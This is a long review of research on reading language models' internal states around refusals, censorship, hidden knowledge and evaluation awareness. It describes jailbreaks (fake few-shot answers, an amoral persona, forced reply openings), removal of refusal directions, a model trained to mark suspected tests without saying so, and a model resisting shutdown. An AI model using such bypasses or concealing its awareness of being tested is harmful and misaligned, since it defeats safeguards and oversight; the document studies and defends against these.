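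With its refusals removed, Qwen3 8B answered accurately in only 1 per cent of 96 responses. It placed Pearl Harbor at Tiananmen and Waterloo in the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the party in the 1950s. Frank reports that 72 per cent of the answers contained a wrong event or date, but the table gives 39 per cent for wrong events and 20 per cent for wrong dates, a total of 59 per cent. Allowing for rounding, the 72 per cent apparently also includes the 14 per cent of answers that strayed from the subject entirely.

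Frank suggests that this model ties its knowledge of the events to its censorship signal. Removing the safety direction from the same model did not make it describe the wrong events, which gives this explanation some support. But the errors could have a simpler cause. A direction that runs from unrelated controls to questions about Tiananmen contains whatever identifies Tiananmen, so removing it should confuse the model about the subject even if censorship is not involved.

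Frank also reversed the component along the direction, instead of setting it to zero, by subtracting a multiple of it. If an activation has a component of 3, removal leaves 0, but subtracting the component twice leaves −3, which ordinary prompts may never produce. Nearly a fifth of the answers were incoherent, so general damage to the model may have caused some of the wrong events. Repeating the experiment with exact removal, and with controls about uncensored events in Chinese history, would help separate these explanations.

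### Refusing without reasoning first

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so censorship can also act on the thinking. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) tested three Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of R1, its large reasoning model. The prompts included 1,455 that other researchers expected the Chinese Communist Party to find objectionable, 513 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The models reasoned before answering most of the harmful and harmless prompts, but on the politically sensitive ones they usually closed the reasoning section without writing anything in it, which Cyberey and Evans call thought suppression.

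| Model size | Prompts | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Political | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
| 1.5 billion | Harmful | 6.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 7 billion | Political | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| 7 billion | Harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| 32 billion | Political | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |
| 32 billion | Harmful | 25.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

In the largest model, 95 per cent of the political refusals came without reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the refusals of harmful requests. This difference is stronger evidence than the cosines that political and safety refusals can work differently, because it measures the model's behaviour. The refusal rates are less informative, since one of the two political collections contains prompts selected because an earlier Qwen model had refused them, which probably raises the rates in models built on Qwen.

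The models skipped reasoning without refusing on 33 to 44 per cent of the political prompts, depending on the model. Cyberey and Evans found that these answers often followed the government's position, so a signal for skipped reasoning could be used to detect narrative steering that a refusal signal would miss. They do not report how many of the answers were slanted, and that number is needed to judge such a detector.

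The signal is available before the model has written anything. The software ends the prompt with a marker that opens the reasoning section. If the model continues with two line breaks, it is about to close the section, and if it continues with one, it will reason normally. The suppression score is the difference between the two probabilities:

$$s = P(\text{two line breaks}) - P(\text{one line break})$$

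With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, for example, the score is 0.85. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Cyberey and Evans weighted the activations at the marker by these scores to compute a direction. On new prompts, positions along this direction correlated closely with the suppression score, and political prompts had the highest average. This is a limited test because the outcome is only one token away, and a reading that predicts the next token well may not predict the slant of the paragraphs that follow.

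The direction also controls the behaviour. Adding it made the model more likely to skip its reasoning, and subtracting it made the model reason. After subtraction, the model listed reasons why the Tiananmen killings are a taboo subject in China, so it had information that it otherwise withheld. Its answer about Taiwan moved from the One-China principle to recognising Taiwan as an independent nation. This is harder to interpret, because changing position on a disputed question doesn't show that the model had been withholding a fact.

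Cyberey and Evans computed a second direction, for refusal, at the last prompt token in eight chat models with up to eight billion parameters. They scored each prompt by the refusal and compliance phrases in the model's sampled answers, so the labels reflect the model's behaviour, unlike those used for many harm probes. But they built and tested this direction on harmful and everyday requests, so its success is weak evidence that it would work on political ones.

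Results from DeepSeek's smaller models may not apply to R1 itself. Casademunt and colleagues considered using one of these, a 70-billion-parameter model built from Meta's Llama. It stated falsehoods much less often than R1 did, possibly because Llama had no political censorship, so they dropped it.

### Telling false answers from true ones

Refusals and skipped reasoning are easy to count, but a false answer is evidence of censorship only if the model has the correct information. Casademunt and colleagues therefore looked for subjects on which Qwen3 models usually give false answers but occasionally correct ones. They generated 960 questions on 12 restricted subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and 90 to test them. To grade the answers, they collected over 1,500 facts from an OpenAI model and had a Google model verify them.

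The strongest evidence of hidden knowledge comes from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Over ten attempts at each question, its answers included 26 per cent of the facts about censored subjects, and 73 per cent after researchers trained it to be honest about unrelated matters. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must already have had the additional facts.

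They then tested whether linear probes can detect the false answers. They trained the probes on pairs of identical statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, with one statement following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. None of the training statements were about politics. The probes still gave useful information when applied to finished answers about censored subjects. But in Qwen3 32B they did worse than showing the model its answer and asking whether it was correct, and in the smaller model they did about as well. When asked this way, the censored models were nearly as good at judging answers as an uncensored one.

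Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained much better results on the same 90 questions. They trained four kinds of probe on a large collection of true and false statements and applied them to six models from Chinese developers. All four had an AUC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. However, they used only answers that a judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which excluded the cases where detection would be hardest. They also found that larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer political falsehoods, so the maximum steering scores that Frank found in the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions may not hold for the whole family. Casademunt and colleagues nevertheless rated the 397-billion-parameter version below 30 out of 100 for honesty on their questions.

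These detectors work on text that the model has already written, unlike the readings by Frank and by Cyberey and Evans:

| Work | Reading | Time of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | Probes and political direction | Before the answer |
| Cyberey and Evans | Refusal direction | Before the answer |
| Cyberey and Evans | Thought-suppression direction | Before the reasoning and the answer |
| China Media Project | Written reasoning, no activations | During the response |
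| Casademunt and colleagues | Probes for false statements | Over the finished answer |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Probes for false statements | After the answer, often with a follow-up question |

The two groups of readings can't replace each other. When Qwen3 answers the same question truthfully in one run and falsely in another, the activation at the final prompt position is identical, so a readout there can't distinguish the two runs, even if a probe works well on the finished answers. A readout at that position could at most estimate how often the model will answer falsely. Casademunt and colleagues' questions would suit a test of this, since each comes with ten answers and the share of false ones varies by question.

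## What can be read behind a refusal?

A probe that flags harmful or censored questions shows only that their subjects are sensitive. The model may also internally represent the content it withholds, such as a number, a name or a procedure. To show that a readout recovers this content, researchers must show that it distinguishes between equally sensitive questions. For example, if a model refuses to estimate any country's average IQ, the readout must recover its separate estimates for France and Peru, rather than the same high sensitivity score for both.

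Honesty training has already shown that Qwen3 holds political facts it leaves out of its answers, but unlike reading the activations, that method changes the model.

### Predicting numbers that models refuse to give

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three chat models, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B, questions with numerical answers about 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. The questions included a country's average IQ, the share of people in an occupation who have a criminal record, and how many hours a leader sleeps. On average, the models refused 63 per cent of the time.

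The researchers obtained the missing numbers with two jailbreaks. One placed five invented questions and answers before the real question, and the other told the model to play a character with no moral rules. The researchers then used the jailbroken model's numbers as labels for the probe. Nobody claims these numbers are true, and some of the quantities can't be measured reliably, so "knowledge" here means what the model outputs when it stops refusing.

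The activations came from a different prompt, which didn't include the refused question. For each country, occupation or person, the researchers gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name, and recorded the activation at the last token after every layer. They then trained a linear probe to predict from that activation the number the model gives when jailbroken. The results therefore concern what a model associates with a name such as Peru in general, and don't show that it works out the answer while refusing.

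For a country's average IQ, the predictions correlated with the jailbroken answers at above 0.8 in all three models, which had refused 58 to 96 per cent of these questions. For occupations, most of Gemma 2 9B's correlations were around 0.7 and some exceeded 0.9. The two smaller models' correlations were much lower, although many were still near 0.6. Results were weaker for leaders and, unsurprisingly, for invented people, about whom the models had nothing to recall.

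A high correlation means that the predictions rise and fall with the answers, but they can still be far from them. If a model answers 80, 90 and 100 for three countries and the probe predicts 40, 45 and 50, the correlation is 1 although every prediction is half the model's answer. The published correlations also come from the best layer for each quantity, apparently chosen on the test data, which inflates them somewhat.

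Gemma 2 9B did not withhold all of the quantities. It never refused to give a country's population or an occupation's yearly income, and it refused to give an occupation's share of women only 10 per cent of the time. Predicting one of these well is therefore weak evidence about refused content.

### Probes trained before the model learned to refuse

Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base versions of the three models, which answer such questions without a jailbreak. They applied these probes, unchanged, to the chat models' activations and compared the predictions with the chat models' jailbroken answers. For many quantities, especially those about countries, the base models' probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat models. They often failed for leaders and invented people, where the ordinary probes were also weak.

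A probe trained on the base model works on the post-trained model only if the relevant information stays in the same place. Suppose the base model stores a quantity in the second number of a two-number activation, and the probe has weights of (0, 1). If post-training moved the quantity to the first number, the probe would read the wrong number and its predictions would be useless. Successful transfer therefore suggests that the model acquired the information in pretraining, and that learning to refuse neither erased nor moved it. Because the probe was not trained on jailbroken answers, its success also makes it less likely that the jailbreak led the model to invent its answers on the spot.

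Much the same is true of ordinary facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B false statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a true statement about Paris, and recorded which replacements led the model to call the statement true. The resulting maps for the base and chat versions correlated at 0.98 or higher. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the chat model too, but the reverse often failed, so post-training had also added something new. A refusal direction computed in the base model, by contrast, had only limited effect in the chat model. Du and colleagues did not test refused facts, but their results are consistent with the model learning the facts before post-training and the refusal during it.

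### Could the probe be supplying the answer?

A probe can predict a number that the model has not stored. Suppose the activation for a country contains its wealth but nothing about IQ, and the jailbroken answers used as labels happen to be higher for richer countries. The probe learns the link between wealth and IQ from those labels, and it then does well on countries it has not seen. Base-model transfer doesn't rule this out, because a country's wealth would also be encoded in the same place before and after post-training.

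Control tasks with random labels would detect a probe that memorises, but not this problem, because the link to wealth is real and carries over to new countries. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) provides a better baseline by replacing language models' activations with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the other words it tends to appear with. Linear probes on these vectors predicted the coordinates of about 7,000 unseen places with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.50 to 0.59, and the year in which historical figures died with an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57. An $R^2$ of 0.50 implies a correlation of at least 0.71 ($\sqrt{0.50} \approx 0.71$).

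Those vectors have no refusal training and can't answer questions, yet their correlations are about as high as many of those for refused quantities. Barenholtz also cites earlier work that predicted countries' population and GDP from word vectors. Language models did considerably better on the places and dates, with reported values of 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama 2, so their activations contain more information than these vectors. It will remain unclear how much of the correlation for refused quantities depends on that additional information until someone tests the word vectors on the same countries and occupations.

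The wealth explanation can be tested directly with a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities agree after removing what both share with a third. With $p$ for the probe's predictions, $a$ for the jailbroken answers and $w$ for wealth,

$$r_{pa \cdot w} = \frac{r_{pa} - r_{pw}\, r_{aw}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{pw}^2)(1 - r_{aw}^2)}}$$

Suppose the predictions correlate with the answers at 0.81, the predictions with wealth at 0.95, and the answers with wealth at 0.85. The partial correlation between predictions and answers, controlling for wealth, is then about 0.02, so the 0.81 would almost entirely reflect wealth. If the partial correlation were still about 0.5 after controlling for wealth, region and other confounders, the case for stored content would be much stronger.

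Shrivastava and Holtzman offer a different argument, that the models use the information in other decisions. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each quantity and asked which member of the pair had more of it. They then gave each country or occupation a score $s$ that best explained the choices under the Bradley-Terry model, in which

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

An occupation that scores one point higher than another is thus chosen over it 73 per cent of the time. In Gemma 2 9B, these scores and the probe ranked occupations similarly for both IQ and the share of women, with rank correlations above 0.7.

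This shows that the model gives similar rankings whether it states a number or picks from a pair, which would be unlikely if it were making up its numbers. But the researchers had to jailbreak the model to get the comparisons too, so the experiment doesn't show that refused content influences answers the model gives freely. They also didn't change the activations, which they would have to do to establish that the model relies on what the probe reads. One of the two examples, the share of women, is a quantity this model seldom refused.

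All of this concerns single numbers in models with fewer than ten billion parameters. A withheld set of instructions has many parts in a particular order, so a probe that outputs one number cannot recover it.

### Two training histories with the same refusals

DangerLens looks for withheld content in the lists of words that the J-lens produces. Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied vision-language models) tested whether two models that refuse equally often can differ in the harmful words on those lists.

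Researchers trained two copies of each of three Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One copy was trained on 1,000 safe answers to harmful requests. The other was trained on 1,000 harmful answers first, then given the same safety training. On 320 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, both copies gave harmful answers less than 0.5 per cent of the time, so they would appear equally safe in a test of their behaviour.

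In the second history, training updated the models' parameters after every four harmful examples but only after every 64 safe ones, so the harmful phase had 250 updates and the safety training about 16. Those 16 updates were enough to stop the harmful answers, but it would not be surprising if they left traces of the earlier phase. The exposed copies also had more training in total. Training a third copy on 1,000 harmless answers before the safety training would show whether the harmful content mattered or just the additional training.

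To compare the copies, the researchers used 800 requests, 100 in each of eight classes:

- physical harm
- self-harm
- sexual and other exploitation
- invasion of privacy
- cyber attacks
- economic crime
- deception
- abuse aimed at a group's identity

They kept the top 20 words from each layer at four positions in the answer. A language model with 32 billion parameters judged first whether each word named something concrete and relevant to the request, and then what role it played, without being told which copy the word came from. They counted only words for harmful goals or the means of achieving them. They excluded words that only recognised the hazard, such as a name for the type of crime, and words for refusing or preventing it.

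This division is meant to separate recognition from access to content. For a request about breaking into computer accounts, one list included "credentials", which the judge classed as a means. The model had refused in a short phrase without that word. After further training on 200 harmful examples, it answered the same request and used the word. Yang and colleagues found this case and five others like it by searching for such matches. "Credentials" appeared in only one of the 72 lists they examined for that request.

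### A small difference between the lists

At all three sizes, the copies with harmful exposure had more harmful words in their lists, but the difference was tiny. It was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 0.106 words per list of 20, or one extra word in about nine lists. At the layer where that model's copies differed most, near the middle, the gap was 0.255 words, or one extra word in about four lists. In the other two models, the gap averaged about 0.07 words across the eight classes.

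The gap was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and hazard class. The largest exceptions were in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the exposed copy had fewer harmful words for cyber attacks and identity-based abuse.

Yang and colleagues trained each pair three times, and the results vary between runs. They tested robustness on one run per model size, picked in advance, and at every size that run had a larger gap than the three-run average. For the largest model, the gap was 0.100, compared with an average of 0.066. The confidence intervals for these robustness tests account only for the choice of prompts, so they understate the uncertainty.

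The size of the gap also depends heavily on the lens:

| Readout, one run per size | 0.5 billion | 4 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens fitted to each copy | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| One J-lens from the original model | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
| Logit lens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

If each copy has its own lens, the word lists could differ only because the lenses differ, even if the activations were alike. The second row rules this out, because the gap remains when both copies share one lens. But sharing a lens more than doubles the gap in the two larger models, so 0.106 is better read as the result of one measurement method than as the amount of hidden content in a model.

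Human annotators confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms that the judge, a language model, had given its top relevance score. This suggests that the judge rarely mistakes a harmless word for an obviously harmful one, but the check didn't measure how many harmful words it missed. The annotators also didn't assess the words' roles, so only the judge decided whether a word named a hazard or a means, and it saw only the request and the word. "Phishing" can name either, and it could appear in "I can't help with phishing" as easily as in a set of instructions.

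Even a perfectly judged list contains only words, so a list that includes "credentials" and "phishing" does not show that the model could explain how to steal anything.

DangerLens also measures models while they are refusing, so it bears only indirectly on their state before the answer. It takes readings at the first content token the model writes and at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through the answer, and the published gaps average over all four positions. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in how the two copies phrase their refusals. The DangerLens judge could just as well score lists from the final prompt position, where Prosvirnin and colleagues apply the J-lens, but no one has yet done this.

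### What happens after more harmful training

Yang and colleagues then trained both copies on up to 1,000 harmful examples and measured how often they gave harmful answers on HarmBench. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the copy with only safety training and the second is for the copy with earlier harmful exposure.

| Model size | Before | After 200 examples | After 400 examples | After 1,000 examples |
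|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.2% / 0.4% | 18.5% / 25.4% | 27.0% / 31.6% | 26.7% / 29.6% |
| 4 billion | 0.2% / 0.0% | 32.9% / 44.8% | 36.1% / 45.9% | 40.7% / 41.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.1% / 0.0% | 43.3% / 47.3% | 43.6% / 47.2% | 45.8% / 51.5% |

The exposed copies gave harmful answers sooner at all three sizes. The difference was clearest in the 4-billion-parameter model, where it was 12 percentage points after 200 examples but had disappeared by 800. In the largest model, it was only 4 points after 200 examples, while individual runs typically varied by 7 or 8 points. The later examples also seem to come from the same collection as the earlier ones, so the exposed copies may partly have been relearning answers they had seen before.

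Developers could use the word lists as a warning if the lists showed which models are easy to corrupt. The 4-billion-parameter model had both the largest gap in its lists and the largest early difference in behaviour, but three model sizes are too few to establish a link. Yang and colleagues describe a suitable test, with 400 further requests and a comparison across hazard classes, but publish no results. Harmful exposure could also have caused the gap and the difference in behaviour separately.

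### Does refusing well require understanding the hazard?

Harmful words behind a refusal may come from the model recognising that a request is harmful, so they aren't necessarily a bad sign. To refuse an innocuously worded request for help getting into a neighbour's house, a model has to recognise that it describes a burglary, and words for the means of burglary may become more likely as it does so. If so, a model without such words would be worse at refusing, because it would recognise only the harmful requests that sound alarming.

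*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. The researchers pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on the same clean text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic text. The researchers also trained probes for toxicity and looked up the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the best probe's direction. About 11 were toxic in the model trained on the most 4chan text, compared with about 6 in the model trained on none.

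By the logic of DangerLens, the model with more toxic words in its readout would look more dangerous. As a base model it did produce more toxic text, but Li and colleagues found that activation steering removed toxicity more easily from models pretrained on a moderate amount of such text. They suggest that more examples give toxicity a direction of its own, so steering against it has fewer side effects. Pretraining on toxic text differs from training a model to comply with harmful requests, so the two experiments are not direct opposites. Together, though, they show that harmful words in a readout can accompany either toxicity that is easier to steer away or greater susceptibility.

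But refusal may need less understanding than this argument assumes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) transplanted parts of the activations from one prompt to another in OLMo, another open-weight model. Transplanting a single dimension that tracked harm affected refusals nearly as much as transplanting a larger set of moral dimensions, although the model's explicit moral judgements kept changing as the set grew. If this holds elsewhere, a model could refuse because of a narrow harm signal while much of what it understands about the request plays no part in the decision. It may still need that understanding to produce the harm signal.

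Comparing the kinds of words could help decide between these readings. If harmful exposure raised the counts of words for recognising and preventing a hazard as much as those for carrying it out, the exposed copies might simply represent harmful subjects in more detail. An increase only in words for goals and means would more strongly suggest a lingering readiness to help. Yang and colleagues counted all these kinds of words, but their published tables give only the combined figure for goals and means.

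## How far can behaviour be inferred from the state before the answer?

A readout at the final prompt position can correctly show what a model has recognised and still fail to predict its answer. The model then samples tokens at random, and each token changes its later states. It may also reason at length before replying. Post-training also teaches models policies for responding to the subjects they recognise, and these policies differ between models.

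### What happens between the reading and the answer

Random sampling limits how well any single state can predict behaviour. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of prompts with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and a readout recovers these probabilities exactly. If researchers run each prompt once, 80 per cent of the refused prompts come from the first half and 80 per cent of the answered ones from the second. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

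$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80$$

Even a perfect readout would therefore score only 0.80. Researchers can avoid this limit by running each prompt many times and comparing the readout with the share of runs in which the model refuses.

The first tokens of the reply can matter even more. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the opening of its reply and let the model continue. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave harmful answers to 1.9 per cent of StrongREJECT requests when it wrote the whole reply, 65.2 per cent after a short forced opening, and 90.4 per cent after a long one. Because attention is causal, the activation at the final prompt position is the same in all three cases, so no readout there could distinguish them.

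A model that reasons before replying can generate hundreds of tokens after its internal state is measured, so a readout taken before the reasoning has to predict what the model will conclude.

The learned policy is easier to deal with because it stays fixed until someone retrains the model. The policy differs between models, as the JADR results and Frank's comparison of Chinese models suggest, so researchers have to recalibrate a readout for each model and each new version.

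### Predicting a known marker

Testing such predictions requires a record of what the model did on each prompt. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to leave one. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer when they believe they are being tested. Further training discouraged the model from mentioning tests or the sign in its reasoning. The sign relates to tests rather than sensitive subjects, but it lets researchers check directly whether an earlier state predicts a later action.

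The system prompt strongly affected how often the marker appeared. The marker was present in 5.0 per cent of answers to HarmBench requests, but in 94.3 per cent when the system prompt described the conversation as an evaluation. When the system prompt ruled out an evaluation, the rate was below 1 per cent on every set of prompts reported.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the marker from the last token before the model's reasoning. They built every readout on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the marker means. They scored each activation by the probability the J-lens gave to chosen words. One version used "fictional" and "simulation", and a longer one compared words about testing, such as "benchmark" and "graded", with words about ordinary use, such as "customer". The table gives the AUCs for both versions and for two linear probes.

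| Prompts | J-lens, two words | J-lens, long lists | Probe trained on reasoning | Probe from 16 sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The median of 0.717 is probably too high, because the long lists were the best of 22 J-lens readouts on these same four sets of prompts. The probe trained on reasoning was also the best of ten. The researchers also tested 12 neutral directions. The 95th percentile of these directions' AUCs had a median of 0.692 across the four sets, so the best probe did no better than a lucky choice of neutral direction.

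The high scores on BBH may only reflect the format of the task. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. The real conversations are better evidence, and both the long word lists and the best probe did well on them.

On WildChat, the J-lens AUC for the long lists fell from 0.821 before the reasoning to 0.566 four tokens into the answer, and on BBH it fell from 0.777 to 0.329. These figures don't support the paper's statement that J-lens scores on WildChat and BBH rise once the answer begins. One of the other probes did reach 0.86 on BBH four tokens into the answer. The later figures are less reliable because the researchers had to drop answers in which the marker had already appeared.

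Some of the failures may come from the marker itself. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test item, but not on those where the model had remarked that the user might be testing it. On the Triggers prompts, the original model mentioned that the user might be testing it in 27 per cent of cases, while the marked model used the marker in only 4.8 per cent. A readout could therefore detect real suspicion on these prompts and still score badly.

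Random sampling may also have lowered some scores. Donnelly and colleagues labelled each prompt from a single run because the overall share of marked answers hardly changed when they repeated the runs. But a stable share doesn't mean that the same prompts get the marker each time. On 200 EvalAwareBench prompts, the share averaged 11.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points over eight runs. If every prompt had the same 11.9 per cent chance, the expected value would be

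$$\sqrt{\frac{0.119 \times 0.881}{200}} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 points, which is not much larger. Chance may therefore largely determine which of these prompts get the marker. On BBH, the standard deviation was 1.1 points, far below the 3.4 expected from chance alone, so mostly the same prompts must have received it. Eight runs give only a rough estimate, but single-run labels seem much safer for BBH than for EvalAwareBench.

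### Information that the model may not use

A probe can read information that has no effect on the answer. Suppose harmful prompts give the activation (2, 2), harmless ones give (0, 0), and the later layers use only the first number. A probe on the second number can always tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Setting that number to zero would make the probe label every prompt harmless, but it wouldn't change the model's answers.

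Conversely, adding a direction can evidently change the answer even if ordinary prompts differ little along it. In the marker study, the probe from 16 sentence pairs, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", had a median AUC of 0.485, which is no better than chance. Yet its direction was the most effective of the five that Donnelly and colleagues tried for steering. Adding it raised the marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2. On a separate set of ordinary conversations, adding the best predictor's direction raised the rate from 4.4 to 12.9 per cent, while adding the sentence-pair direction at the same strength raised it to 23.6.

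Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, also found that detection worked better than control. The model had to choose between accepting a shutdown and letting the process run. A detector found 75 per cent of 96 unseen shutdown scenarios, and 90 per cent of its alarms were correct. Steering changed the choice to shutdown in only two of those scenarios, each time in only one of the two orders of the options. The detector and the steering relied on different features, so this is not a clean test of whether the model uses the detector's features. Steering also had nothing to change in scenarios where the model already accepted the shutdown.

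### Interventions that backfire

Interventions such as Arditi and colleagues' removal of a refusal direction can show that a direction affects the answer, which a probe cannot show. But the published effects are averages, and effects on individual prompts can vary widely.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in Llama 2 7B in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour or attitude. For each set, they computed a steering vector from 250 examples and added it to the model's activations while the model answered 500 others. The average effect was in the intended direction, but for about a third of all questions the vector made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent, depending on the behaviour.

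Many of these reversals may be small. Suppose the intended answer has a logit of 2.0 and the other answer 1.0, and steering changes them to 2.4 and 1.6. The question counts as a reversal because the gap has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.8, although the intended answer still has the higher logit. Even so, a 50 per cent reversal rate is what one would expect from a vector with no consistent effect.

Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better for behaviours where the activations for the two answers overlapped less along the steering vector, so good separation is some evidence that a direction will affect behaviour. But they recorded these activations at the answer token, after supplying the answer, so the finding may not hold for readings at the end of the prompt.

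They also found that vectors computed from seven kinds of training prompt worked about equally well, although some pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity as low as 0.07. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), confirmed both the variation between prompts and the similar effects of different vectors.

A successful intervention on a set of prompts doesn't establish what the direction does on any one of them. To explain a single refusal, researchers have to intervene on that prompt and check the size and sign of the effect.

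### Following the signal into the answer

Reading a few tokens of the answer should reduce the uncertainty. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested this with logits alone, in four chat models of seven to nine billion parameters. They gave each model 60 harmful requests in each of three jailbreak formats, for a total of 720 runs. At each step $t$, they computed

$$S_t = \text{average logit of compliance words} - \text{average logit of refusal words}$$

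and tested how well this margin predicted which jailbreaks would succeed.

| Reading | AUC, all runs together | Average AUC within each model and format |
|---|---|---|
| Final prompt position | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| First three answer tokens | 0.723 | 0.705 |
| First five answer tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Whole answer | 0.758 | 0.750 |

The first five tokens add much more in the first column than in the second. The first column pools all runs, so its AUC also compares runs from different models, whose margins are on different scales. At the final prompt position, Qwen's average margin on harmful requests was between 7 and 12, depending on the format, and Llama's was between 0.6 and 4.4. For someone monitoring one model against one kind of jailbreak, the first five tokens added little on average. The second column is uncertain, though, because three of its twelve combinations had five or fewer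 successful jailbreaks.

Park and colleagues also tested a rule that stops a reply if refusal words have not taken the lead within five tokens. It reduced successful jailbreaks from 39.6 to 13.1 per cent and stopped none of the plain harmless requests, but it stopped 46.0 per cent of harmless requests written in the same formats as the jailbreaks. Also requiring a warning sign at the final prompt position lowered this to 12.6 per cent, so the earlier reading was useful when combined with the later ones.

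The rule raised no false alarms on plain requests, but one would not expect refusal words to take the lead in a helpful answer. The margin may turn negative for reasons unrelated to refusal. In one jailbreak format, its average over the answer was negative for harmless requests in three of the four models. The rule needs testing on a wide range of ordinary conversations before anyone relies on it.

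### Restoring a refusal from the earlier state

The state before the answer can also be useful when it no longer matches the model's behaviour. Yang, Zhao and Li tracked J-lens scores for refusal words and harm words in models of four to eight billion parameters whose answers were forced to begin with given text. Both scores fell as the forced text grew longer, but only the refusal score dropped to the level seen with harmless prompts. This fits Zhao and colleagues' evidence that models have separate signals for harm and refusal.

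Their defence, J-Anchor, reads both scores just before the reply begins and measures them in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. If the readings are high enough, it sets a target for the refusal score:

$$z^{*} = \rho \, \max(z_{\text{refusal}}, z_{\text{harm}})$$

Here $\rho$ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. With a refusal score of 1.5, a harm score of 2 and $\rho$ = 3, the target is 6. If the refusal score has fallen to 0.5 by the end of the forced text, J-Anchor adds enough of the refusal direction to raise it by 5.5. The full method does this for several refusal directions at each of many layers. Yang, Zhao and Li call this restoration, but it also amplifies the signal, because the target can be several times the original refusal score.

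The table shows the share of StrongREJECT requests that led to harmful answers, first after a short forced opening and then after a long one.

| Model | No defence | Random directions | Difference of means | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% / 90.4% | 49.5% / 80.5% | 1.3% / 4.5% | 1.0% / 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% / 92.3% | 0.3% / 0.3% | 0.0% / 1.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3% / 91.7% | 45.4% / 59.1% | 1.0% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
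| Qwen3 8B | 67.7% / 90.7% | 34.5% / 53.0% | 4.8% / 17.9% | 3.8% / 11.5% |

In three models, J-Anchor worked far better than random directions, which supports the claim that the refusal direction matters. In Gemma, random directions worked almost as well, so the result there may only show that a strong disturbance stops harmful answers. The J-lens did modestly better than an ordinary difference of means, although the researchers tuned the settings for the difference of means on the test benchmarks.

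J-Anchor's side effects were fairly small. Wrongful refusals on XSTest rose from 12.0 to 16.0 per cent in Gemma and stayed about the same in Llama and Qwen3.5. On OKTest, they rose from 11.7 to 17.0 per cent in Qwen3.5. J-Anchor's success suggests that the state before the answer contains usable information about how the model would have treated the request without interference. That state is still not a reliable forecast of the model's behaviour when someone else writes the opening of the answer.

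### Can models alter their own readings?

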